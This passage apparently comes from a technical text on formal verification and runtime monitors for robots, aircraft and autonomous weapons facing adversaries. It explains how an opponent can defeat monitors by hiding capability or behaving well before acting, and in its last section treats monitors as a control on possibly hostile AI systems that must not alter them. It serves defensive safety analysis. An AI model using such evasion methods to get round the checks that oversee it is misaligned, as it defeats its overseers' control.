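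Finding out which components an attacker controls is even harder than detecting an attack. If some set of at most 2k components allows an undetectable attack, then there is an attack on k components that a monitor can't trace to the right ones.

These results assume an attacker who knows the system's equations and full state, and many real attackers know less. But real readings are noisy, and Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that noise does not eliminate undetectable attacks and may let an attacker hide additional ones.

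### A false bound does no harm until the opponent exceeds it

The safety theorem for model monitors applies as long as every measured step fits the model, even if the opponent could have done something the model rules out. Suppose the proof assumes that an object's top speed is 6 metres per second, but it can really reach 10. While the object stays at or below 6, every step fits the model, so the theorem still applies even though the assumed top speed is wrong.

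A false bound invalidates predictions. The loop invariant guarantees that the robot can stop in time only if the object stays within the bound while the robot brakes.

The robot from the obstacle avoidance proof drives at 4 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. At 17 metres from the object, the proof still allows it to hold its speed. If the object approaches at 10 metres per second, a monitor with an accurate speed sensor raises the alarm after 0.1 seconds, when the distance is 15.6 metres. The robot brakes at once, but the two collide about 1.2 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at roughly 1.6 metres per second.

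The robot would have needed to start at least 25.4 metres from the object to stop before it arrived. The robot travels 0.4 metres before the alarm and 4 metres while braking, which takes 2.1 seconds in total, and the object covers 21 metres in that time. With a starting distance of 30 metres, the alarm would be early enough for any object slower than about 12 metres per second. Whether a prompt alarm is early enough therefore depends on how much room the robot has beyond what the proof requires.

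Mitsch and Platzer advise engineers to revise a model if its monitor fails frequently. This advice works for ordinary modelling errors, which tend to recur, but an opponent may exceed the bound only once, when it matters most.

### Common assumptions about an adversary

The table applies these results to assumptions that safety proofs make about opponents or that engineers might want to make.

| Assumption | What the monitor needs | Earliest detection | Can it be in time? |
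|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is at most V | Speed, or positions at two times | First reading after the excess | Yes, with enough spare distance |
| Acceleration is at most a | Speeds at two times, or positions at three | When the change in speed exceeds the limit by more than sensor error can explain | Yes, but noise often delays it |
| There are at most N craft | Positions of all craft nearby | When an extra craft comes within sensor range | Only if the range is longer than the distance needed to react |
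| The opponent needs at least τ seconds to react | Its motion and the moment it could first notice the manoeuvre, in several encounters | When coincidence has become implausible | Not in the first encounter |
| Sensor readings are wrong by at most Δ | A second sensor or a model of the motion | First reading that contradicts either | Yes, unless the false readings fit both |
| The opponent follows a traffic rule | Every quantity in the rule | First breach | Yes, if the safety margin allows for a breach |
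| The opponent does not aim to collide | No sensor measures this | Readings alone never refute it | No |

Noise can delay detection even for speed. Suppose a sensor measures only positions, with an error of up to 10 centimetres, and an object moves steadily at 7 metres per second although the assumed maximum V is 6. As with the drifting intruder speed, a check that compares successive readings may never raise an alarm, because it has to accept changes of up to 80 centimetres per 0.1-second cycle and the object moves only 70. A check that uses the whole history raises an alarm after at most five cycles, because the object has then moved 50 centimetres farther than V allows and measurement errors can account for at most 40.

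Acceleration is harder to measure. If each speed reading may be off by 0.1 metres per second, two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart leave an uncertainty of 2 metres per second squared. That is larger than the limit in the most permissive proof for ACAS X, which requires the intruder's vertical acceleration to stay below g/8, or about 1.2 metres per second squared. Readings a second apart would reduce the uncertainty to 0.2, but the monitor would have to wait a second and could miss a short burst of acceleration.

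Sensor range determines whether a false assumption about the number of craft shows up in the data in time. The robot in the example needs 17 clear metres to hold its speed. With a range of 15 metres, it would detect an unexpected object only after it should have started braking.

Reaction time describes how an opponent's behaviour depends on what the opponent perceives, even though it looks like a physical quantity. If an intruder turns 0.2 seconds after the robot does, the intruder may have reacted unusually fast or may have been about to turn anyway. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with encounters in which the robot did not turn.

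## Hidden intent and concealed capability

An adversary can hide both its intent and its capabilities. An engineer can write a safety proof that holds whatever the adversary intends, but every proof about an adversary requires some limit on what the adversary can do.

### When a proof depends on aims

In the obstacle avoidance example, the 17.5-metre clearance protects the robot whatever the object is trying to do. But 12.9 of those metres allow for an object moving at its top speed of 6 metres per second straight towards the robot. Few pedestrians do that, so an engineer may be tempted to assume something about how the object will choose to move.

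If the proof assumes that the object cooperates by braking at 3 metres per second squared from the moment the robot starts braking, the object covers at most 6.6 metres and the required clearance falls to 11.2 metres. Assuming that the object obeys a traffic rule requiring such braking has the same effect. If the proof assumes that the object follows a likely path that never brings it closer, the clearance falls to 4.6 metres, which is the distance the robot covers before it stops.

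A hostile object can exploit any of these assumptions. If the robot relies on the object to brake when they are 11.2 metres apart, but the object continues at 6 metres per second, they collide after about 1.2 seconds, while the robot is still moving at 1.8 metres per second. A check on the object's speed raises no alarm because the object never exceeds its assumed top speed. A check on its braking does raise an alarm, but by then the robot is already braking as hard as it can.

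### Why behaviour does not reveal aims

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation, and it is the most an observer can learn. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

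An intruder aircraft that always turns away before it nears other traffic may have a pilot who wants to keep a safe distance and plans well. The same behaviour fits a pilot who wants to collide but always picks the action that serves this aim worst, or a pilot who wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. The three explanations predict the same action in every situation, so no further observation can tell them apart.

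The incompetent-attacker and fixed-routine explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. By this measure, these two are about as simple as any. Two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function, turn the well-meaning pilot into the incompetent attacker. The program for the fixed routine contains little more than the behaviour itself, which every other explanation must also reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's aims or rationality that observation cannot supply.

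This result has limited importance for a defender, because anyone who knew the intruder's whole policy could predict every move without knowing the aim. A real defender has seen only a few runs and wants to use the aim to predict what the intruder will do in a new situation. The more practical difficulty is that different policies can produce the same behavior in every run seen so far. For example, a pilot who always avoids collisions and one who avoids them until a particular aircraft appears have the same record until that aircraft appears.

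*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives examples from ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a person at an upstairs window may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. Ramos argues that soldiers can weigh context and social cues and that machines cannot, so people should keep the decision to kill. Context helps because it adds information from outside the scene. But Ramos also recounts a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the attack, and it wounded two American soldiers. Human observers face the same ambiguity as a monitor, even when several sources agree.

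### Routes chosen to mislead

An opponent who knows how the observer reasons can make the ambiguity last longer. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina, 2017) studies this with an observer who knows the possible destinations and considers those with smaller detours more probable. The detour for a destination is the distance travelled so far, plus the shortest remaining distance to it, minus the shortest distance to it from the start. The traveller can hide the real destination by keeping the ranking undecided, or suggest a false one by heading towards it first.

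For example, suppose an intruder starts 500 metres from both a fuel depot and a harmless car park, which are 600 metres apart. If the intruder walks straight to the depot, the observer can identify the destination early. After 100 metres, the detour is zero for the depot and about 82 metres for the car park. If the intruder instead walks towards the point halfway between them, both detours stay equal for 400 metres. The intruder then turns and walks the last 300 metres to the depot. The deception adds 200 metres to the direct route, for a total of 700 metres.

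Masters and Sardina express the limit of this kind of deception as the last point on a path at which the observer can still be wrong. In the example, the observer judges the nearer destination more likely. On open ground, an intruder heading for the depot must at some point become nearer to it than to the car park, and is then at least 300 metres from the depot. The intruder moves at 6 metres per second, so the observer has at least 50 seconds' warning on any route.

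This guarantee depends on the distance between the destinations. For a moving robot, the hostile destination may be the robot itself and the harmless one a spot two metres in front of it. If both are equally far from the object's starting point, the ranking can stay undecided until the object is one metre away. At 6 metres per second that leaves about 0.17 seconds, but the robot needs about two seconds to stop.

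An observer who expects deception can stop treating a detour as evidence against a destination. But a wandering path then provides little evidence of where the traveller is going, so the observer has to regard more destinations as possible for longer.

### What statistical prediction can contribute

Most people near a robot are not trying to deceive it, and their movements are fairly regular. Jaime Fisac, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) make good use of this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They assume that a person usually chooses actions that serve some goal, with probabilities

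```
P(action)  ∝  exp( β · Q(action) )
```

where Q measures how well an action serves the goal. If β is large, the person almost always takes the best action. If β is zero, every action is equally probable. The robot treats β as its confidence in the model and updates it while watching the person. When someone walks around an obstacle that the robot doesn't know about, β falls and the predicted region widens, so the robot keeps a greater distance. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation and on a small quadcopter flying near a person.

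This is a better design than a predictor with fixed confidence, because the robot responds when its model of the person stops working. But the response takes time, and an opponent can lengthen the delay by first behaving as expected. In a simplified version, a confident model gives the expected direction a probability of 95% and divides the rest equally among four others, while an uncertain model gives each of the five directions 20%. If the robot starts with 90% trust in the confident model, one unexpected step reduces this to 36%. If the person first takes ten expected steps, it takes seven unexpected ones to bring the trust below half. At ten updates per second, an object moving at 6 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in that time. Giving less weight to old evidence shortens the delay, but then ordinary changes of direction also lower the robot's trust more easily.

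A predictor's alarms can also be mostly false when hostile objects are rare. Suppose a predictor recognises 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one object in 10,000 is hostile. Only about 1% of its alarms then concern a hostile object, and an operator who has seen a hundred false alarms may ignore the real one.

Prediction works best where an error can delay the robot but not make it unsafe. The robot can use prediction to choose among commands that are safe for every possible motion of the object. For example, it might plan a route behind a pedestrian who seems to be crossing, while the controller monitor still requires the full clearance. If the pedestrian turns back, the robot must stop or reroute, but the safety proof still applies. The prediction doesn't help in a space too narrow for the full clearance.

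### Observed performance is a lower bound

The full clearance protects the robot from a hostile object only if the top speed V is correct, and the object's past speeds give only a lower limit on how fast it can move.

Statistical methods can extrapolate from a record under certain assumptions. If the speeds in successive encounters are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the probability that the next speed exceeds all n previous ones is at most 1/(n + 1), or one in 1,000 after 999 encounters. Engineers use more elaborate versions of this reasoning to estimate, for example, how high a river may rise in a century. Past floods can be a fair sample of the river's behavior because no one chooses which floods occur.

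An opponent who controls the record can make it unrepresentative. If their vehicle can reach 10 metres per second, they may drive it at 6 or less in 999 encounters and at 10 in the next. The calculation gives a probability of one in 1,000 for an event that the opponent has already planned. A longer record does not help, because the opponent can keep to the lower speed for as long as the deception is worth the effort.

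Observed behaviour is better evidence of an adversary's limits when holding back would harm the adversary. If a vehicle stayed below 6 metres per second while a pursuer caught and destroyed it, it probably could not go faster. The same speed on a quiet patrol is very weak evidence of a limit. Even the first inference assumes that the adversary wanted to save the vehicle, but an adversary might sacrifice one vehicle to keep the others' top speed secret.

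Armed forces hold back abilities in this way as a matter of policy, reserving some equipment settings and procedures, called war reserve modes, for wartime. The US *Department of Defense Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* calls them "wartime reserve modes" and includes those of sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. It says the modes help if opposing commanders do not know or understand them before they are used, but that opponents who knew of them in advance could exploit or neutralise them. It adds that forces use them "seldom, if ever" before a war or emergency.

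A radar might transmit on one set of frequencies in peacetime and switch to another in war. An opponent who has recorded its peacetime signals for years would then have no recordings of the wartime ones. A similar risk affects a runtime monitor's measurement error bound Δ. If a jammer has never shifted a position reading by more than half a metre, its operator may not have used its full power.

### An alarm that is correct and too late

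A concealed top speed can defeat the robot's monitor even if the monitor works as designed. Suppose the robot has the same brakes, acceleration and 0.1-second control cycle as before. It is driving at 4 metres per second, assumes that objects move at no more than V = 6 metres per second, and is just over 17.5 metres from an object that has always moved slowly. The object now approaches at 10 metres per second. The distance satisfies the clearance formula for V = 6, but V = 10 would have required about 26.1 metres.

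The sensor measures the object's position with an error of at most 0.5 metres, and a monitor that stores the readings checks whether all of them so far are consistent with a speed of at most 6. For simplicity, the error affects only this check, and the controller knows the true distance.

| Time | Distance | Robot's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 17.5 m | 4.0 m/s | The robot accelerates, as the proof permits |
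| 0.1 s | 16.1 m | 4.1 m/s | The robot starts to brake fully |
| 0.3 s | 13.3 m | 3.7 m/s | Alarm, if the readings happen to be exact |
| 0.6 s | 9.3 m | 3.1 m/s | Latest possible alarm |
| 1.35 s | 0 m | 1.6 m/s | Collision |

The robot brakes at 0.1 seconds because its controller requires it to. It would have had to brake then even if the object had moved at 6 metres per second, since the original distance left room for only one cycle of acceleration.

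The alarm comes later because the monitor has to allow for noise. The object moves one metre per cycle, which is 0.4 metres more than V permits. Errors in the first and latest readings could together account for one metre of apparent motion, so the monitor raises the alarm only when the measured excess is more than one metre. If the readings are exact, this takes three cycles, when the excess reaches 1.2 metres. If the errors hide as much of the motion as they can, the true excess has to be more than two metres, which takes six cycles.

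The alarm is correct in both cases but has no effect, because the fallback is full braking and the robot has already been braking fully for at least 0.2 seconds. Even if the robot had braked at time zero, it would still have been moving at about 1.2 metres per second when the object hit it after 1.4 seconds. The false value of V therefore breaks the passive safety guarantee, under which the robot would have been standing still at impact.

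An opponent who can choose when to speed up has an advantage. A robot driving at 4 metres per second must be at least 24 metres from an object approaching at 10 metres per second to stop before it arrives. If the opponent first reveals the higher speed at a shorter distance, any alarm comes too late. If the robot holds its speed until the alarm, the object must start its run at least 28.2 metres away for the robot to stop in time after a three-cycle delay, or 32.4 metres away after a six-cycle delay.

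### Wider bounds, larger margins and outside evidence

A designer can raise V before the first encounter. With V = 10, a robot at 17.5 metres may accelerate only if its speed is at most about 2.7 metres per second, instead of 4. This lower limit protects the robot from the object in the example, but not from one that can reach 12 metres per second.

Physical laws can limit what an opponent can do regardless of what it has shown, but such limits tend to be wide. A wheeled vehicle with good tyres on dry ground can gain at most about 8 metres per second every second. In the 2.15 seconds that the robot needs to accelerate for one cycle and stop, a vehicle starting from rest could cover about 18.5 metres. The robot would therefore need 23.1 metres of clearance from a parked vehicle, compared with 17.5 metres from any object under the original assumption. If the vehicle were already moving at 3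 metres per second, the robot would need 29.5 metres. Friction limits only objects that push against the ground, so the calculation does not cover a thrown object or one with a rocket motor.

Another option is to keep V = 6 and add enough spare distance for an alarm to come in time, but in this example that takes more distance than assuming V = 10. A robot that relies on the alarm needs between 28.2 and 32.4 metres to be safe from an object moving at 10 metres per second. A robot whose proof assumes V = 10 needs only 25.4 metres to hold its speed, because it doesn't wait for the monitor to collect evidence. With a perfect speed sensor, the alarm would come after one cycle and the two distances would be equal. Spare distance can still help against events that the designer did not think to include in the proof.

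Outside intelligence can justify an upper limit, for example if analysts have inspected the motor, captured a similar vehicle or calculated its maximum power from its size and weight. But this evidence can go out of date when the opponent changes the motor, and militaries keep war reserve modes secret to deny opposing forces such evidence.

Uncertain intelligence is also hard to convert into an acceptable risk. Suppose analysts give a 1% probability that a type of vehicle has a hidden faster mode. Every vehicle of that type would share the mode, so there is a 1% chance that all of the next 1,000 vehicles have it, and probably none do. This differs from a risk in which about ten of every 1,000 vehicles are fast, because a fleet of robots that relies on the lower speed could fail everywhere on the same day.

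Restricting where the machine operates can make a bound true instead of merely plausible. In a closed warehouse, the owner can limit the speed of every vehicle and keep others out with a fence. These controls justify V only while the fence holds, so someone has to guard against a breach, and the robot has to stop before an intruder gets within reach.

Ramos suggests that autonomous weapon systems may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, because sensors can distinguish objects more easily there. These places may also provide more distance between a first sighting and a dangerous approach, which gives a monitor more time. However, they do not reveal a concealed mode, so a missile's top speed can remain unknown even when its radar signal is clear.

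### What US policy requires of weapons tests

The US military has to deal with hidden capability when it approves weapons that select and engage targets without further operator action. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of these and semi-autonomous weapons to provide "sufficient confidence" that they function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

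In the first version, from 2012, the Department of Defense wrote that these measures would "ensure" proper functioning against adaptive adversaries, and it did not mention realistic and practicable countermeasures. Scharre (2023), a director of studies at the think tank CNAS, calls the new standard of confidence a softer requirement. It also more accurately describes what a test can achieve. A team that plays the enemy can try only the countermeasures it knows or can invent, so a weapon that withstands them may still fail against a countermeasure the real enemy has kept secret.

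The phrase "realistic and practicable" implies a bound on the adversary's capability, because someone has to judge which countermeasures are practicable for an opponent. The directive does not require anyone to state that bound as a number or to prove that the weapon is safe within it. A proof would cover every action within the bound, including combinations that no test team thought of, but it would first require a model that fits the real weapon. The failed attempt to use a derived monitor on a military vehicle shows how hard it can be to write such a model, even for driving between waypoints.

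Other provisions cover changes after approval. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Before fielding, the officials must also verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures. A new enemy tactic might therefore lead to more testing even if nobody has modified the weapon. But each of these steps requires someone to anticipate or learn of the countermeasure, and a war reserve mode may not become known until it defeats the weapon.

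The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. Scharre notes that the geographic limit was new in 2023. A monitor can check both limits without knowing the enemy's aims, because time and position describe the weapon itself. It still needs a trustworthy clock and position sensor, which an enemy may try to jam or spoof. Ending the engagement serves as a fallback, and like full braking, it can come too late.

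Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements, which apply however the military acquires the weapon.

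These rules may change. A presidential memorandum from June directs the Secretary of War to issue an updated directive, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the deadline was early September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed the disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

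Senator Ruben Gallego worries that a rapid revision of the directive could shorten testing. In a letter to the Secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any change that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgement over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 text, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. These reports could reveal countermeasures that testing missed, but only after an enemy had used them.

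## Learned controllers and models revised during operation

Tests can also miss a mistake in the machine's own software, especially if the software learned its behaviour from data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each outcome, and gradually comes to choose the actions that led to higher rewards more often. The result is a huge table or a neural network, which is a function with many numerical parameters set by training. An engineer could in principle write such a controller into the hybrid program and prove it safe along with the rest of the system. For ACAS X, Platzer estimates that this program would have about half a trillion cases.

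A derived monitor avoids this because the proof doesn't depend on how a command was produced. Engineers can run the monitor as a guard that checks each command, or use its formula as a requirement and prove before deployment that the network always meets it.

### Guarding a controller while it learns

In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published a method of the first kind, called justified speculative control. The learner proposes a command, and the controller monitor either accepts it or makes the learner choose another. This provides the usual guarantee for an untrusted controller, which holds as long as the motion fits the model.

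The guard can be added after training, which is simple, but it then blocks some of the commands the learner is used to giving. It can also run during training. Platzer reports that this speeds up learning considerably, because the monitor flags a bad decision immediately. Suppose the robot from the obstacle avoidance proof accelerates when it is too close to an object. Without the monitor, a crash might follow two seconds later, and the learner would have to work out which of some 20 decisions caused it. However, a learner trained with the guard may come to rely on it, and it never learns the effects of commands the proof doesn't allow unless it can try them in a simulator.

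When the model no longer fits, the method turns the monitor into a score. For the water tank, a simple score would be the negative of the absolute difference between the measured and predicted levels. If the model predicts a level of 7, a reading of 7.1 scores −0.1 and a reading of 7.4 scores −0.4. The learner receives the score as a reward, so it tends to steer back towards conditions where the model is right.

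This recovery is reasonable for a car that has strayed onto ice, since the car can leave the ice. It is much less useful against an object that has exceeded its assumed top speed, because nothing the robot does will make the old limit true again. The recovery is not proven to succeed in either case. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, state that the earlier method gives no formal guarantee once the assumptions about the environment are false.

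### Proving that a neural network obeys the monitor

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use the controller monitor before the machine ever runs. Let J be the loop invariant and g the network, which computes a command from the measured state. They require

```
for every state:   J  →  controller monitor accepts the command g(state)
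```

A verification tool then searches for a counterexample, a state in which J is true and the network's command fails the monitor. If there is none, the proved controller could also have issued any command the network can issue. Every run of the network is therefore a run of the model, and the original safety proof covers it for an unlimited time. Most other tools that analyse a network together with the machine it controls give guarantees only for a fixed period.

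A network that passes verification never issues bad commands, so it needs no fallback for them. The machine still needs a model monitor to check its physical motion.

The search is hard because braking distances involve squares, while efficient tools for neural networks accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curved boundary between straight pieces, give the simplified problem to an existing tool, and check every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. They also avoid examining the same inputs repeatedly. For their aircraft example, expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, and their method needed about 19,000.

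The aircraft example uses networks that other researchers had proposed for the vertical part of ACAS X. Each has six layers of 45 units, the largest size that Teuber and colleagues had verified. For intruders that stay at one altitude, they checked whether the network's next advisory is safe after each of eight previous advisories. It is always safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. After the other six, the next advisory is sometimes unsafe, and the tool took between about three and a half and five and a half hours per case to list all the unsafe regions, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428. In one of these regions, the network reverses a climb advisory to a descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft are dangerously close.

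A partial search with intruders that climb or descend also found counterexamples for the two advisories that had passed. An adversary could therefore defeat the proved networks just by changing altitude.

Another network in the study steered an airship through simulated wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. Random testing rarely produces such gusts, but an adversary who could choose the disturbance would choose them almost every time.

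*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) extends this work to cars, and Prebet, Teuber and Platzer have published accompanying software for highway driving.

### Keeping several models and discarding the refuted ones

Both uses of the monitor depend on a single model. Fulton and Platzer start with several, such as one in which an obstacle stands still and one in which it moves in a circle. They produce the variants by editing a model and its proof together. For example, an automatic edit turns the standing obstacle into a circling one by adding the equations for circular motion, changing the controller to keep clear of the whole circle, and inserting the missing proof steps. Each variant gets its own model monitor and controller monitor.

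During operation, every control cycle goes through three steps:

```
discard each model whose model monitor rejects the last observed step
keep only the commands that all remaining controller monitors accept
let the learner choose among these commands
```

The theorem guarantees that the machine never reaches an unsafe state if one of the models is accurate and, in every state, all remaining models accept at least one common command. The accurate model's monitor accepts every step, so that model stays on the list, and the learner can choose only commands that pass its controller monitor. The second condition can fail if one model requires braking and another requires getting out of the way quickly.

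The theorem does not apply if the list contains no accurate model, or if the sensor is so noisy that the accurate model gets discarded. If the list becomes empty, the published loop allows every command because no monitor remains to reject one. A designer should have the fallback take over at that point.

A shorter list of models usually leaves the learner more freedom, so a second version of the algorithm experiments by preferring commands for which the remaining models predict different outcomes, much as a driver taps the brakes to find out how slippery the road is. If such a command exists in every state for every false model, and is safe under all the models, the probability that a false model stays on the list tends to zero.

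Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between training episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the method had no safety violations and had 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control, which uses one model.

An opponent that knows the list of models can exploit it. Suppose a robot has two models of a parked vehicle, "it stands still" and "it circles a post at constant speed". The vehicle stays still for one control cycle, which refutes the second model, so the robot may now drive much closer. Then the vehicle moves. The theorem is still true, but it never applied, because neither model describes a vehicle that waits and then moves.

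Adding the model "it may move in any way at up to 6 metres per second" closes this gap. But standing still is consistent with that model, so good behaviour never removes the model from the list, and the robot has to keep the full clearance for as long as the vehicle is around. Similarly, slow driving never removes the limit of 10 from a list containing the limits 6 and 10. The method is safe in these cases because it doesn't relax its assumptions when the vehicle behaves well.

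### Shields with proved parameters

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* proves one model safe for all values of an unknown number, such as the slope of a railway track, within given bounds. This is less clumsy than representing the number with a list of models. A shield here is a controller monitor with a fallback. The machine can tighten the bounds as it takes measurements, so the proof also has to show that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

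In one of the simulations, a train travels at 30 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second squared. A downhill slope can cancel up to 3 of those 4, so without measurements the shield has to allow 30²/(2·1) = 450 metres for stopping. If the train finds that the slope at its current position cancels at most 1, the slope can cancel at most 1 + 0.0025·450 = 2.125 over the next 450 metres, because its effect is known to change by no more than 0.0025 per metre. This leaves a deceleration of at least 4 − 2.125 = 1.875, so the shield needs to allow only 240 metres.

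Measurements are noisy, so the bound on the slope can only be probable. The shield averages several readings and adds a margin. If the standard deviation of the noise is σ and the tolerated probability of error is one in a million, the margin for n readings taken at the same place is about

```
4.75·σ / √n
```

With σ = 1, a single reading needs a margin of 4.75, which makes it useless here, while 25 readings need only 0.95.

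Each such estimate uses up part of a safety budget ε, the total probability of error that the designer will accept. When the budget is used up, the shield keeps its latest global bounds and makes no further estimates from noisy data. By the theorem, all states of a run are safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the model is right about both the motion and the noise.

A learned policy may decide when to use the budget and which readings to combine, but it must make both choices before it receives the readings' values. Otherwise it could pick the most favorable ones, and the lowest of 25 readings typically lies about two standard deviations below the true value. The shield also never reuses a reading in a later cycle, because the machine's position by then may depend on that reading.

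In the main comparison, which simulated four case studies, no shielded learner crashed, while unshielded ones crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training. Tightening the bounds improved performance over a fixed shield in every case. The number of crashes also depended on the budget. One version of the train crashed 124 times on average during training with a budget of 0.1 per episode, and 0.3 times with a budget of 0.001.

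### An intruder that passes the compliance test

Only the fourth case study involves another agent. An aircraft meets an intruder after 40 seconds and has to pass it with enough vertical separation. (The article gives the required distance as 500 metres in one place and 200 in another.) If the intruder does not follow the rules of ACAS X, the shield treats it as an adversary. A compliant intruder that starts below the aircraft never accelerates upwards.

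The shield tests for compliance twice, with a radio call at second 5 and an analysis of the flight path at second 10. Each test has a one in 10,000 probability of wrongly passing a non-compliant intruder. The limit is one in 10 million per encounter, so the shield needs both tests to pass. The model treats their errors as independent, which makes the probability that both are wrong one in 100 million.

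Once the intruder has passed, the shield's calculation no longer includes possible upward acceleration. With 30 seconds left and a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, this lowers the highest altitude included in the calculation by 3·30²/2 = 1,350 metres. The aircraft can then make a much gentler manoeuvre, which is the purpose of the test.

A hostile pilot can pass both tests with near certainty by answering the radio correctly and flying by the rules for ten seconds. The figure of one in 100 million does not apply to such a pilot, because it described honest mistakes. In the remaining 30 seconds, an intruder in level flight could climb about 1,080 metres without exceeding the model's limit of 50 metres per second on vertical speed. The shield cannot reclassify the intruder during the climb, because compliance is a fixed yes or no for the whole encounter.

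The simulations could not have shown this, because every simulated intruder chose one acceleration at the start and kept it until the end. The zero crashes in this case study are therefore good evidence about careless intruders, but not about ones that behave well at first and badly later.

The train does not have this problem, because measuring a hill does not change its slope, and the limit of 0.0025 per metre follows from how people build railways. Measurements justify tightening a bound on a quantity that nobody can change during the run. An opponent can change its speed or stop being polite, so its good behaviour so far should never narrow the range of actions the proof allows it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* lets the designer decide which quantities count as fixed.

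### Dropping a rule after a breach

Revision can also widen an assumption. Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff's traffic prediction method computes all the positions each nearby vehicle could reach within the next few seconds, given physical limits and traffic rules. The automated car then plans a path that avoids them. If a vehicle breaks a rule, the method stops assuming that rule for that vehicle, and the predicted region grows. The prediction contains the vehicle's true position as long as the vehicle respects the remaining limits and rules.

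Dropping an assumption is sound because it can only add possible movements, a guarantee that learning from good behaviour lacks. Whether this helps depends on when the assumption is broken. Suppose two cars approach each other at 20 metres per second on a two-lane road. The automated car assumes that oncoming traffic keeps to its own lane, but the other car swerves across when it is 40 metres away. Even if the automated car immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, they collide after about 1.1 seconds, while it is still moving at 11 metres per second.

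Switching to a wider model preserves the safety guarantee only if the current state satisfies the wider model's loop invariant. The robot in the obstacle avoidance example needs 24 metres of clearance if objects can reach 10 metres per second. If it has at least that much clearance when it detects the higher speed, it can switch models and keep the guarantee. At 20 metres it can still switch, but the new proof does not cover it.

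On ordinary roads, narrow assumptions about other drivers, with a rule for dropping them, are still a sensible compromise. Cars could not pass each other on a two-lane road if each had to allow for the other swerving across, and a driver who visibly breaks a rule, such as the speed limit, often does so early enough for others to adjust. An attacker, however, can obey every rule until the violation that causes a fatal crash.

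### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending this style of assurance from single machines to AI systems in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the water tank, these three parts would be the hybrid program, the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m, and KeYmaera X. Checks during operation compare the world model with what happens, much as a model monitor does.

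Even when the controller is learned, a controller monitor's guarantee does not depend on the controller's objective. If the safety proof covers every command the monitor accepts, it holds whether the AI system choosing among them is hostile or clumsy. The system must also have no other way to affect the world and no means of altering the monitor or its sensor readings. VeriPhy relies on a similar assumption about the sandbox's memory.

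The world model is the weak point. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying AI dangers involve systems too complex to model precisely, such as the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues do not dispute the first point, since they define the guarantee relative to the world model. They also allow the model to express uncertainty and the guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

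This answers the charge that the framework promises certainty about the real world, but it does less to show that anyone can build a good enough model. A wide margin of uncertainty can make up for missing knowledge about a robot's surroundings, though it makes the robot slower. A model for judging whether new molecules are poisonous might rule out all of them if it allowed for everything biologists don't know. Where people are involved, a probability bound is also weaker because it depends on assumptions about their behaviour that they can discover and exploit, as the hostile pilot does with the compliance test.

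The framework looks most convincing for tasks with few variables, well-understood physics and a working fallback. Even for these tasks, the gap between proof and practice is still considerable in late 2026. The 270-unit networks that Teuber and colleagues verified are tiny compared with the AI systems that prompted the proposal, and Ishii's Autoware study, from October 2026, relied on recordings of simulated drives.
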